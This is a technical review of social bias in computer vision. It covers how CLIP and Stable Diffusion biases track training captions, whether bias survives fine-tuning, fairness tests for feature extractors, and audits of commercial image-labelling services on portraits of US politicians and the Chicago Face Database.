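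The researchers tested whether the detector missed some groups more often than others. They found only small differences, which went in opposite directions on Phase and FACET. In a manual check of 200 images, the detector had missed at least one person in 7.5% of them and drawn a box around something that was not a person in 10%.

### From captions to bias in the model

With the labels, the team could study how closely a model's gender bias follows its training data. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the captions that contained the word and kept those whose pictures showed only men or only women. They measured bias in the data as the share of these pictures that showed women.

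For CLIP, they measured the bias of a word c as:

d(c) = (mean similarity to women's pictures − mean similarity to men's pictures) ÷ standard deviation over all the pictures

They then plotted one measure against the other and fitted a straight line. For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the line accounted for 71% of the variation between words when they measured CLIP's bias with pictures from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of pictures. The pattern was similar for 12 CLIP models.

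For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each word and measured the share that showed women. The linear fit accounted for 64% of the variation in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to have a similar mix of people.

These results are the source of the claim that the data predicts 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage is the share of the variation in bias between words that the data predicts. A word that appears with more women than another in the data is usually also more strongly associated with women in the model. The percentage does not mean that the model has 60% to 70% as much bias as the data, or that the rest comes from the model. If a model exaggerated every skew in the data by half, the relationship would still be a straight line and the data would predict 100%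 of the variation. The fit therefore does not show whether a model copies or amplifies the bias in its data.

Some of the agreement could also come from the labelling. InternVL3-2B, one of the three models behind the gender classifier, also labelled the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated. In the human check, the classifier sometimes based its gender labels on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If the classifier and InternVL3-2B both tended to label people in hard hats as men, "builder" would look more male in the data and in the generated pictures. They rarely mislabel men and women who are clearly visible, so this is unlikely to account for most of the 0.80 correlation.

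The fit is good evidence that counts of who appears with which word contain much of the information needed to predict gender bias. It is weaker evidence that these patterns cause the bias, because nobody retrained the model on changed data. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few pictures of people who were not white had captions with the chosen words. The researchers suggest testing race on rebalanced data, which would mean training new models from scratch.

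## Whether bias survives fine-tuning

CLIP's gender associations closely follow the captions it learned from, but many developers fine-tune a pre-trained model, or train a small classifier on its features, before they use it. Researchers call it bias transfer when a bias persists through this step. Developers should choose the pre-trained model carefully if bias transfers easily, and focus on the new data if that data overwrites the bias. Experiments since 2020 have had conflicting results, partly because researchers retrained different parts of the model and partly because they measured bias differently.

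### An association test for image features

Psychologists use the implicit association test to measure associations that people may not notice or admit to. For example, someone who associates flowers with pleasantness pairs the two faster than insects and pleasantness (*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, 2022). A network has no comparable reaction time, so Steed and Caliskan compared image features instead in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (2020).

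Their Image Embedding Association Test needs four sets of pictures. To test gender and work, X could be men, Y women, A career scenes such as offices, and B family scenes. Each picture w of a person gets a score:

s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w to A − mean cosine similarity of w to B

The effect size compares the two groups' scores:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

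A positive d means the men's pictures are more similar to the career scenes, relative to the family scenes, than the women's pictures are. With groups of equal size, d lies between −2 and 2. It measures how clearly the groups separate, so a tiny but consistent difference in similarity can give a large d. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the researchers reassigned the pictures between X and Y in every possible way and counted how often the difference was larger than with the original grouping.

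The study tested two models trained on ImageNet's pictures without labels. OpenAI's iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel, and Google's SimCLRv2 by matching altered versions of the same picture. Of 15 associations, most well documented in people, 8 appeared in at least one model at a lenient significance level of 0.1. Across both models, 13 of the 30 results met that threshold, when about three would be expected by chance. The table gives the effect size, d, for six of the associations. All the positive values met the threshold and none of the negative ones did.

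| Association | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| European Americans with pleasant, African Americans with unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Lighter skin with pleasant, darker skin with unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 | −0.19 |
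| Thin people with pleasant, fat people with unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 | −0.30 |

Both models were trained on the same pictures, yet their results differ on science, skin tone and weight, so the training data alone does not determine the result. The test pictures matter too. iGPT showed no significant bias in favor of white over Black people with six pictures per group, but with 40 newly collected pictures per group, the effect size d was 1.16 in the stereotyped direction.

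The result also depends on which layer supplies the features, and *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that the right layer varies with the model and its training. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's features from the 20th of its 48 layers, the layer that works best for recognising objects. The features iGPT uses to predict the next pixel showed very little significant bias.

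Even so, the pictures iGPT produced from those predictions were strongly stereotyped. The researchers gave it ten artificial faces, cropped below the neck, and had it complete each picture eight times. Women wore a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of their completions, while men were shirtless or in a low-cut top in 7.5% of theirs and wore a suit or other work clothes in 42.5%. Ten faces are too few for a reliable rate, but the example shows that a model with a low association score can still produce biased output.

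Biased features do not necessarily lead to biased decisions. A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, and if the features that encode gender do not help with its task, training can leave their weights near zero. An association score is therefore a reason to test the finished system, but it is a poor substitute for measuring that system's error rates.

### Biases that persist after fine-tuning

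Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested finished classifiers. They begin with a simple case that shows why a bias might persist. Suppose a linear classifier has weights w, and a developer fine-tunes it on n pictures with features x₁ to xₙ. Each training step adds some multiple of a picture's features to the weights, so the result always has the form:

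w_new = w_old + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

If a direction v is perpendicular to the features of every fine-tuning picture, then w_new·v = w_old·v, and the classifier responds to v as before. With 500 features and 100 pictures, its response stays the same along at least 400 independent directions. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same can happen in them. If whatever triggers a bias never varies in the new data, training does little to correct that bias.

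The researchers then planted a bias by putting a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog pictures. They trained a network called ResNet-18 on the result and fine-tuned it on other datasets that had no squares. Adding the square to test pictures made the network misclassify many that it had previously got right. The effect was strongest when they froze every layer except the last, and weaker when they retrained the whole network. They next added squares at random to the fine-tuning pictures, so that a square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained every layer, but not when they froze all but the last.

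Ordinary ImageNet models also carry biases that nobody introduced deliberately. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories that don't include fences. When they overlaid a chain-link pattern on the test pictures, the model's predictions shifted heavily towards one category. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift.

In the first of two experiments involving people, the original training data showed dogs with people and cats without them. After fine-tuning on 485 pictures of dogs and 485 of cats, all without people, the model was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present, even when every layer was retrained.

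The second experiment used CelebA's celebrity photographs to train a model to tell old faces from young ones. The 10,000 training faces were 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men, so the model learned to treat men as old. In one version, the researchers then fine-tuned it on 2,500 new faces from each of the four groups. It remained more sensitive to gender than a model first trained on balanced data.

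### Changing the fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They retrained every layer of a ResNet-50 in all their experiments. They usually used few images, because developers rely most on pre-trained models when data is scarce.

Researchers made an extremely biased starting model by training a network to tell men from women in CelebA. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They fine-tuned all four on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 new tasks, such as detecting glasses, and measured bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. On seven tasks, the model trained on gender was no more biased than the comparison models. It was more biased on the other four: detecting earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

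Bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, or when there were few fine-tuning pictures. With about 512 pictures, the starting model no longer mattered for earrings. For eye bags, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender, that took about 4,096. Models trained from scratch were fairer, but much less accurate until they had far more data.

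The researchers then varied the share of women among people with the attribute in the fine-tuning data. In the test data, 20% of the people with eye bags were women. The table shows results for MoCo, which was pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, after fine-tuning on different mixes. Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random person with eye bags above a random person without them.

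| Women among fine-tuning faces with eye bags | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

If 500 of the fine-tuning pictures showed eye bags, raising the share of women among them from 20% to 30% would mean replacing 50 pictures of men with 50 of women. That takes much less work than rebuilding a pre-training dataset of millions. Developers who cannot collect more pictures can give the existing ones of women more weight. This worked less well than replacing pictures, narrowing the gap from −0.45 to −0.34 at 30% and to −0.17 at 40%.

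A similar approach helped with objects that were rare in a model's pre-training data. Wang and Russakovsky took a model pre-trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, and fine-tuned it to recognise household objects from around the world. When 10% of the 128 fine-tuning pictures came from a geographically diverse set called Dollar Street, the model was right 8.4% of the time on that set, compared with 13.1% for a model pre-trained on more diverse data. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20%, about 13 more pictures, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%. The study did not fine-tune the other model on the same extra pictures, so it does not show that pre-training no longer mattered.

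Each of these simple tasks involves one yes-or-no attribute and one known bias. Results on COCO's everyday scenes were less consistent, though the gender gaps there were very small to begin with. In real data, a change that weakens one correlation may strengthen another.

### Whether frozen layers explain the disagreement

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. The yellow-square experiment supports this, since counterexamples removed the bias only when every layer could change. The dog experiment is also consistent with this explanation, because its fine-tuning pictures contained no people and therefore no counterexamples.

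The age experiment conflicts with the eye-bag result. The main age results come from a model with frozen layers, but an appendix reports that the gender bias also survived when Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network on equal numbers of old and young men and women. They fine-tuned on 10,000 faces, more than twice as many as the eye-bag task needed before the choice of starting model stopped affecting the results.

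There is also evidence that freezing a model's earlier layers need not preserve its bias. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that retraining only the last layer can overcome a misleading correlation. In the experiments most similar to Wang and Russakovsky's, Kirichenko and colleagues had about 130,000 faces.

Freezing is therefore only part of the explanation, and other differences between the two studies could matter. In the age experiment, the original model had already learned the final task using gender as a shortcut, so it would have made relatively few errors for fine-tuning to correct. The eye-bag models were first trained on a different task. Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-18, which kept more of the planted bias after full retraining than the other designs they tried.

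The two studies also used different standards of success. Salman and colleagues counted any extra sensitivity to gender as transfer. Wang and Russakovsky looked for a large reduction in bias with little loss of accuracy, and their best eye-bag result still left a small gap. Both could be right, since fine-tuning could remove most of a bias and leave some of it. Settling the matter would take one experiment that varies the frozen layers, the amount of data and the original task separately, which neither study ran.

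### Supervised and self-supervised models

How a model was pre-trained might also affect what bias it keeps after fine-tuning. Supervised models learn from human-assigned labels, while self-supervised models learn from the images alone. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, compared six models before and after fine-tuning on COCO or on Open Images, a larger and noisier collection.

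For each model, they measured how similar pictures of, say, a woman with a surfboard were to pictures of a surfboard alone, and did the same for men and for other objects. They ranked these pairs by similarity before and after fine-tuning. Their bias transfer score is the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order did not change.

| Model | Pre-training | Score after COCO | Score after Open Images |
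|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet with labels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT-M | Larger ImageNet with labels | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | Web images with captions | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR | ImageNet without labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| MoCo | ImageNet without labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Ranjit and colleagues' scores give little support to their conclusion that supervised models trained on large datasets are more likely to keep their biases. The fairest comparison is between ResNet-50, SimCLR and MoCo, which share a network design and training images. MoCo kept less bias than the supervised ResNet-50, but SimCLR kept about as much after fine-tuning on COCO and more after Open Images. Another supervised model, ResNet-18, had the lowest score after COCO. The p-values also imply that the scores are based on only about nine pairs for COCO and twelve for Open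 Images, so even the difference between MoCo and ResNet-50 could be due to chance.

The score also doesn't reflect the size of the gender differences. If fine-tuning halved every difference but kept the pairs in order, the score would still be 1. The study's association tests do measure strength, and they show that fine-tuning data can add a bias as well as remove one. After fine-tuning on Open Images, all six models significantly associated men with cars and women with fashion, including two that had not done so before. In the same test with surfboards instead of cars, four models lost or reversed the association after fine-tuning.

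### CLIP inside captioning and question-answering systems

Developers often build a system that describes pictures by joining CLIP to a language model. They freeze both and train only a small connector, which converts CLIP's features into a form the language model can use. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built ten such systems that differed only in their version of CLIP. The ten versions had similar general accuracy but different amounts of measured bias.

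They then checked whether more biased versions of CLIP led to more biased captions or answers. Of 28 rank correlations across several bias measures, most were weak. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06, so none was significant at the usual 0.05 level. A version of CLIP that performed better on one group also didn't reliably lead to a system that performed better on that group.

Ramos and colleagues think the connector is the reason. It has to fit every CLIP to the same language model, so training makes the systems' features more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after, where 1 means identical. Here the differences in bias faded even though CLIP itself stayed frozen, perhaps because the connector learned from more than half a million captioned images.

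The conclusion that pre-training bias is "largely irrelevant" to bias in the finished system goes too far. A test on ten models would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about three times in ten. More importantly, a correlation can only detect biases that differ between models. If all ten versions of CLIP linked nurses with women equally strongly, and all ten finished systems described every nurse as a woman, the correlation would not reveal this shared bias. The result is good evidence against choosing a CLIP model by its bias score, but it does not show that the finished systems are free of CLIP's stereotypes.

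The study also found that bias scores depend on what the pictures show. Across 29 versions of CLIP, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. A model's gender bias on pictures of sport had almost no correlation with its overall score (−0.01).

### Uncurated images and two ideas of fair features

Some researchers have proposed choosing models by the fairness of their features. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, designed three tests that work on almost any pre-trained vision model:

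- **Retrieval:** find the face in a database whose features are closest to those of a test face, and check whether the two people have the same gender label.
- **Harmful labels:** fine-tune the model to predict ImageNet categories, then count how often it gives people an animal label or "prison".
- **Geography:** fine-tune it in the same way, then compare its accuracy on household objects across regions and incomes.

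Another Meta team applied these tests to its own model, SEER, which learned without labels from a billion random public Instagram images. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) argue in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* that training on such images produces fairer features than training on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of faces for which retrieval returned someone of the same gender. The first three models have the same network design, and the last is a larger version with 10 billion parameters.

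| Pre-training | Men | Women | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | 91.8 | 67.5 | 75.1 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet without labels | 93.0 | 62.1 | 71.6 | 50.3 |
| Instagram without labels | 96.1 | 86.7 | 93.7 | 78.2 |
| Instagram without labels, larger model | 95.8 | 93.9 | 96.8 | 90.3 |

With ImageNet pictures, the gender gap grew from 24 to 31 percentage points when the labels were removed. It fell to 9 with Instagram pictures and to 2 with the larger model. The study does not show that the lack of curation was responsible for the improvement, because the Instagram set was also hundreds of times larger than ImageNet and had far more pictures of people. A curated set of a billion faces and everyday scenes might have reduced the gap as much.

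The other two tests gave more mixed results. SEER rarely gave people harmful labels, but the larger version labelled about 90% of women "face" or "people" and only about 58% of men. It often gave men labels such as "beard", which may be correct, so the gap of roughly 30 points can't be read as a difference in error rates. On household objects, the smaller SEER model's accuracy was 59.5% for low-income homes and 86.0% for high-income ones, compared with 48.3% and 77.9% for the supervised ImageNet model. This SEER model was more accurate for both groups, but the gap between them was only slightly smaller, at 26.5 points instead of 29.6.

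Under the retrieval test, features are fair if they identify gender equally well for everyone. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) uses nearly the opposite standard, under which features are biased if they distinguish demographic groups at all. Features that contain no information about gender would therefore pass this test but fail the retrieval test.

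Krug and Stober studied three ImageNet classifiers, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They averaged each network's response to faces from 126 combinations of age, race and gender, and compared the patterns. Age made the largest difference in all three networks, especially for infants and people over 70. Race made less difference. Gender differences appeared mostly between ages 10 and 59, when hairstyles, makeup and facial hair differ most.

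They also trained linear classifiers to identify the 126 groups from the features. The classifiers separated the training faces well in the middle layers but did poorly on new faces. A linear classifier can memorise almost any labels when it has at most about 115 training faces per group and tens of thousands of features, as in some layers, so the training accuracy is weak evidence of bias. The averaged patterns are better evidence that the networks respond to age.

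The more useful idea of fairness depends on the application. A photo search for "my grandmother" needs features that encode age and gender and work equally well for everyone, while a tool that screens job applicants by video would be safer with features that encode neither age nor gender. Neither test measures errors in applications like these, and the developers of the three indicators warn against treating them as a complete definition of fairness.

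### Choosing a model, its layers and its data

Retraining the whole network is the safer default for a developer who knows which bias to worry about, provided that the fine-tuning data includes counterexamples. A classifier of old and young faces, for example, needs pictures of old women and young men. Retraining every layer on pictures of women alone would not teach it how to classify men by age. The age experiment suggests that even a balanced set may leave some bias behind.

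Developers can reduce bias even when they have to freeze the model. *FairSplit* (2026) trains a small extra layer on frozen features and selects the part of its output that a classifier may use. On three frozen models, including two versions of CLIP, this reduced every measured gender gap in judging who looked young while keeping at least 95% of the average precision. In a fully retrained model that predicted whether someone was 30 or older, the gap between the shares of men and women classified as 30 or older fell from 23.0 to 9.5 points. This gap measures demographic parity, so some of it could reflect real age differences between the men and women in the pictures.

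Removing the biased parts of a network has so far achieved less. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) identified four components in CLIP's last layer that contributed to gender bias in recognising occupations. Switching them off lowered the bias measure only from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly improved accuracy. Age bias was more spread out and harder to remove. Retraining only the last layer may therefore miss much of the bias, at least for age.

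*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends reducing bias in the pre-trained model, because this has reduced bias transfer in language models. That is sensible advice for the companies that train such models, but their customers can rarely retrain them. A small team will probably gain more from a few dozen well-chosen pictures than from a long search for the least biased model. The choice of model matters most when the team has only a few hundred pictures and the attribute is subtle. In that case, it makes sense to fine-tune two or three candidates on the same data and compare them.

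The comparison should use the finished system's error rates for each group, measured on pictures like those it will handle. This can take almost as much data as the fine-tuning. To measure a false positive rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 400 pictures without the attribute for each group. For men and women alone, that is 800 test pictures, compared with the 1,024 that Wang and Russakovsky used to fine-tune each model.

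## Image-labelling services and the photographs of US politicians

Social scientists who study photographs often use a commercial service instead of training or fine-tuning a model. The service returns a short list of words describing what each picture shows. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, cite a comparison in which Google's service, Cloud Vision, labelled 1,818 images in under five minutes, while a human coder needed almost 35 hours. Co-author Lockhart (2020) writes in *Gender bias in image labeling systems* that the team had set out to study how members of the US Congress use pictures on Twitter, but questions about the method grew into a separate paper.

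### A control set and 198,170 tweeted images

To test a labelling service, a researcher has to know what the pictures show, but people buy labels because they don't have that information. Schwemmer and colleagues dealt with this problem by using two sets of pictures from the same politicians.

The first set was the official portraits of members of the 115th Congress. Each shows one person in business clothes looking at the camera, usually against a plain background, and the person's gender, age and occupation are public. The portraits served as a control image set, a uniform collection for testing a tool before using it on more varied pictures. Because they are so alike, a large difference between the labels for men and women probably comes from the tool. The portraits also include hair, jewellery and clothing, which laboratory face photographs often crop out but which appear in the ordinary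 pictures that labelling services process.

The second set was 198,170 images that the members tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018. Crowdworkers checked 9,250 of them, chosen to favour rare labels and members from under-represented groups. For each image, at least three workers saw five possible labels, some that Google's tool had given to that image and others that it had given to different images. They ticked the labels that applied and recorded whether they saw any men, women or children.

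### Women the tool did not detect

At the time, Google's tool had an object detector that reported men and women separately. Google later removed this function along with its other gender labels. The detector found women in 75.5% of women's portraits and men in 85.8% of men's. In the tweeted pictures, it found 25.8% of the women that the crowdworkers saw and 45.3% of the men. It rarely reported people whom the crowdworkers had not seen.

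A miss in a portrait could mean that the tool found nobody or got the gender wrong. Wrong gender explains few of the misses, because the tool reported a man in only 1.8% of the portraits that didn't show a man.

The larger gap in the tweets is harder to interpret. If women stood at the edge of a group or in a crowd more often than men, a detector could miss more of them for that reason alone. This cannot explain the 10-point gap in the portraits, but it could explain the rest of the 20-point gap in the tweets. The sample also over-represented unusual pictures, so 25.8% is not the detection rate for a typical tweet.

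*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) calls it "erasure" when a tagging system fails to apply correct tags that indicate membership of a social group. Erasure gives researchers wrong counts. If a collection had 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the tool detected them at the rates it did in the tweets, it would report 453 men and 258 women. Women would seem to be 36% of the people instead of half.

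### Correct labels, chosen unevenly

The tool's labels did well in the usual accuracy check. Crowdworkers mostly ticked the labels it had given a picture and left random labels blank, and more of them agreed with a label when the tool's confidence in it was higher.

A picture has far more correct labels than a service returns, so the labels can all be correct and still differ in kind between men and women. Google's tool gave an average of 5.3 labels per tweeted image. It labelled a portrait of Congresswoman Lucille Roybal-Allard "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair", and one of Senator Steve Daines "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson".

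Three researchers sorted the portrait labels into categories, and their team estimated how many labels in each category men and women received, adjusting for race, age and party. On average, women's portraits received 5.3 labels for physical traits and men's received 1.8. Women's portraits received 3.0 labels for occupation and men's received 4.7.

Of the 25 labels most typical of women's portraits, 19 described appearance, compared with nine of the 25 most typical of men's, according to Biometric Update's *For image recognition systems the world still looks like 'Daddy Knows Best'*. However, the tool gave more clothing labels to men than to women, and six of the men's nine appearance labels were about clothing.

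Everyone in the portraits had the same job, but "television presenter" was the only occupation the tool assigned more often to women than to men. It assigned "white collar worker", "military officer" and "hotel manager" more often to men.

Schwemmer and colleagues define this kind of bias as a breach of conditional demographic parity, which requires a tool to return a label equally often for each group when the pictures have the same content:

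P(label | thing in the picture, woman) = P(label | thing in the picture, man)

Ordinary demographic parity has no such condition. When the condition is that the labelled thing is present in the image, conditional demographic parity is the same as equal opportunity, applied to one label at a time.

Hair is a good test because almost everyone has some. The researchers checked the portraits by hand and found no visible hair in 2% of the women's, because of hats, and 3% of the men's, because of baldness. Another 7% of the men had hair only at the sides. Even if those men count as having none, 98% of women and 90% of men had visible hair. Google's tool gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women. Had it labelled visible hair at the same rate in men, at least 46% of the men would have received the label, but only a tiny percentage did.

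The condition is arguably too loose, because long hair is more noticeable than short hair and a tool might reasonably mention it more often. This can't be tested on the portraits, since no congressman had long hair. But the tool also applied the labels "brown hair" and "black hair" mostly to women, and hair colour doesn't depend on length. Some of that difference could still be accurate if more of the men had grey hair, which the count of visible hair did not record.

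Measuring bias in the label "smile" depends on judging correctly who is smiling. The tool gave this label to over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men. By the researchers' count, 91% of the women and 86% of the men were smiling, so the tool labelled almost every smiling woman and at most 29% of the smiling men. They still advise against using the label at all, because many expressions were borderline and observers disagree about what counts as a smile.

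### How "girl" becomes a finding about congresswomen

A researcher who skipped the portraits could reach a false conclusion by following normal practice:

1. The researcher runs the tweeted pictures through Google's tool and counts each label separately for congresswomen's and congressmen's accounts.
2. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance, picks out the labels that differ most. "Girl" appears on about 5% of the women's images and 1.5% of the men's. The women's list also includes "fashion", "youth" and "friendship", and the men's includes "official", "vehicle", "technology" and "meeting".
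3. People check a sample of the labels and agree with most of them.
4. The researcher concludes that congresswomen tweet more about girls and fashion, and congressmen more about official business and technology.

The conclusion fits a familiar stereotype, so reviewers might not question it. But the tool also gave the label "girl" to the official portraits of congresswomen, the youngest of whom was 34, and it gave appearance labels such as "beauty" mostly to women. If a congresswoman tweets pictures of herself, the tool will therefore give them such labels even if she posts nothing about children or fashion.

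The effect could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose 35% of the images each member posts are pictures of themselves, and the tool labels 10% of those pictures "girl" for congresswomen and none for congressmen. That alone would add 3.5 percentage points to the women's figure, the whole gap between 5% and 1.5%.

The control portraits don't show how much of the gap in the tweeted images arose this way, and congresswomen may also tweet more pictures of girls. Lockhart says that only an unbiased audit of the tweeted images could tell. The portraits also show no cars or meetings, so they can't test whether the tool mentions cars more readily when a man is in the picture. Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that the labels are too biased to support meaningful conclusions about how men and women in politics communicate visually. The evidence of bias is strong for labels that describe people,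 but the gap in "vehicle" labels between men's and women's tweets is untested and could be real.

The same fault can distort research that isn't about gender. Judging by the labels, Democrats also tweeted more pictures of children than Republicans did, but more of the Democrats in Congress were women. Suppose a third of one party's members and a tenth of the other's are women, and everyone tweets equally often. If the tool applies "girl" to 5% of women's images and 1.5% of men's, the label would appear on about 2.7% of the first party's images and 1.9% of the second's, even if party made no difference. Comparing the parties separately among women and among men would remove this artefact. It would not help with a comparison between women and men, because the tool itself labels their images differently.

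### Amazon, Microsoft and ethnicity

Schwemmer and colleagues repeated the portrait analysis with Amazon's and Microsoft's services. Amazon's gave men labels such as "attorney" and "executive", and women "teen", "girl", "kid" and "home decor". Microsoft's made more obvious mistakes, labelling portraits of congresswomen "cake" and "kitchen" though none showed either. An ordinary accuracy check would catch Microsoft's errors but not most of Google's uneven choices of label. The replication covered only the portraits, so it doesn't show how the other two services would label the tweeted pictures.

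The team found no substantial effect of ethnicity or party on how many labels of each kind Google's tool assigned. The ethnicity result is weaker evidence than the gender result because the study coded ethnicity only as white or non-white. If the tool gave one non-white group more occupation labels and another fewer, the differences could cancel out.

An earlier audit, *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019), tested six services in October 2018 and divided people by gender and into four racial groups. IBM's service gave some people occupational labels such as "scientist", "entertainer" and "orator". The published regression implies that it did so for about 47% of Black women and 47% of white men, but only 3% of Black men. Combining Black men and Black women into one group would have hidden most of that difference.

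### Six services on identical grey T-shirts

Kyriakou and colleagues used the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database as a control set. The people in them wear identical T-shirts and have neutral expressions, so clothing and smiles can't explain a difference between groups, whereas they might in the photographs of members of Congress. Other researchers later used the same portraits to test whether CLIP would label people "criminal".

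All six services used gendered words, though none was a dedicated gender classifier. The researchers counted a portrait as tagged male if it had more masculine than feminine words, and as tagged female if it had more feminine than masculine words. The table gives approximate percentages calculated from the published counts. Where a row's percentages for men or for women add up to less than 100, the service gave the remaining portraits either no gendered words or equal numbers of masculine and feminine ones.

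| Service | Men tagged male | Men tagged female | Women tagged female | Women tagged male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 23 | 21 | 87 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 100 | 0 | 41 | 22 |
| Google | 50 | 0 | 3 | under 1 |
| IBM | 41 | 1 | 40 | 7 |
| Imagga | 98 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Microsoft | 98 | 0 | 4 | 48 |

Imagga and Microsoft tagged about half or more of the women as male. Among the example portraits in the paper, Imagga tagged two women with "beard", and Microsoft tagged all three women with "necktie". Amazon made the opposite error and tagged a fifth of the men as female. Google and IBM mostly avoided the problem by using gendered words for fewer than half of the people. A researcher who used these tags to count men and women could therefore find a majority of men or a majority of women, depending on the service.

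Race affected the results too. The regression figures imply that Clarifai tagged gender correctly for about 78% of Asian people and 60% of Black people, and IBM for 44% and 31%. IBM's figures are lower mostly because it left out gender tags, not because it assigned wrong ones.

The services also labelled people's looks. Imagga gave labels such as "attractive" or "handsome" to 98% of the portraits, and Clarifai did so for 72%. Google's only label of this kind was "beauty", which it gave to 32 people, all women. Clarifai used "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women, and gave Black people fewer labels of this kind than any other group. It gave the label "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men.

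Nobody can say which of the 597 people are attractive or look intelligent, so these tags have no error rate, and Kyriakou and colleagues could only compare how often each group received them. The pictures are nearly identical apart from the faces and hair, and neither is evidence of intelligence. It is therefore harder to argue here than in the Congress study that the tool was only describing differences in how men and women present themselves.

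### Leaving out women and minorities

Some researchers have avoided unequal group sizes by removing the smaller groups from the data. In *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images*, Xi, Ma and colleagues (2019) gathered 296,461 Facebook images from 319 members of Congress, of whom 66 were women and 55 were not white. They kept only white men, 68 from each party, and used 150 photographs from each man.

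Xi and colleagues trained a network to guess a politician's party from photographs, using only white men. Schwemmer and colleagues describe this restriction as a way to sidestep gender and racial bias. Xi and colleagues' stated reason is that the parties differ in their shares of women and minorities, so the network could have used gender or race to guess the party. The network was right for 59.3% of single photographs, and for 82.4% of politicians when it averaged its scores over all their pictures.

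The exclusion removed that shortcut, but not the labelling tool's bias. The team also used Google's labels to describe how the parties differed, and found "military officer" on 5.8% of Republicans' photographs and 3.8% of Democrats'. Those photographs still showed other people, over a third of them women. Men made up a similar share of these people in both parties' photographs (64.5% for Republicans and 63.0% for Democrats), so a gender bias in the labels would have affected both parties about equally. The share of white people differed much more (82.9% and 71.2%), so a racial bias could have distorted the comparison.

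This reduced the sample from 319 politicians to 136. At least 62 of those left out were white men, excluded to balance the parties or because they had posted too few photographs. The study reports that Republicans smile more and that conservatives favour images of the military and other established institutions, but its evidence covers only white men. Women in politics might present themselves differently, which the study could not test because its sample included none.

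Schwemmer and colleagues call exclusion a last resort and warn that it steers research away from questions about inequality. That seems right, although exclusion was a reasonable way to stop the network from using gender as a shortcut. A less restrictive design would keep everyone and report each group separately. The results for 66 women would be less precise, but readers could see whether they had the same direction as the results for men. Researchers can also correct statistically for an error they have measured.

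### Retests and later use

In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues repeated the audit in August 2021, running the same 597 portraits through five of the services. IBM was closing its service by then. Gender tags had become more accurate overall, but error rates were still higher for Black people.

In the second test, Google no longer returned gender tags, age tags or "beauty". Clarifai had dropped "attractive" but added "beautiful", and Imagga had added "cover girl". Barlas and colleagues point out that the services may still use the missing tags for other pictures.

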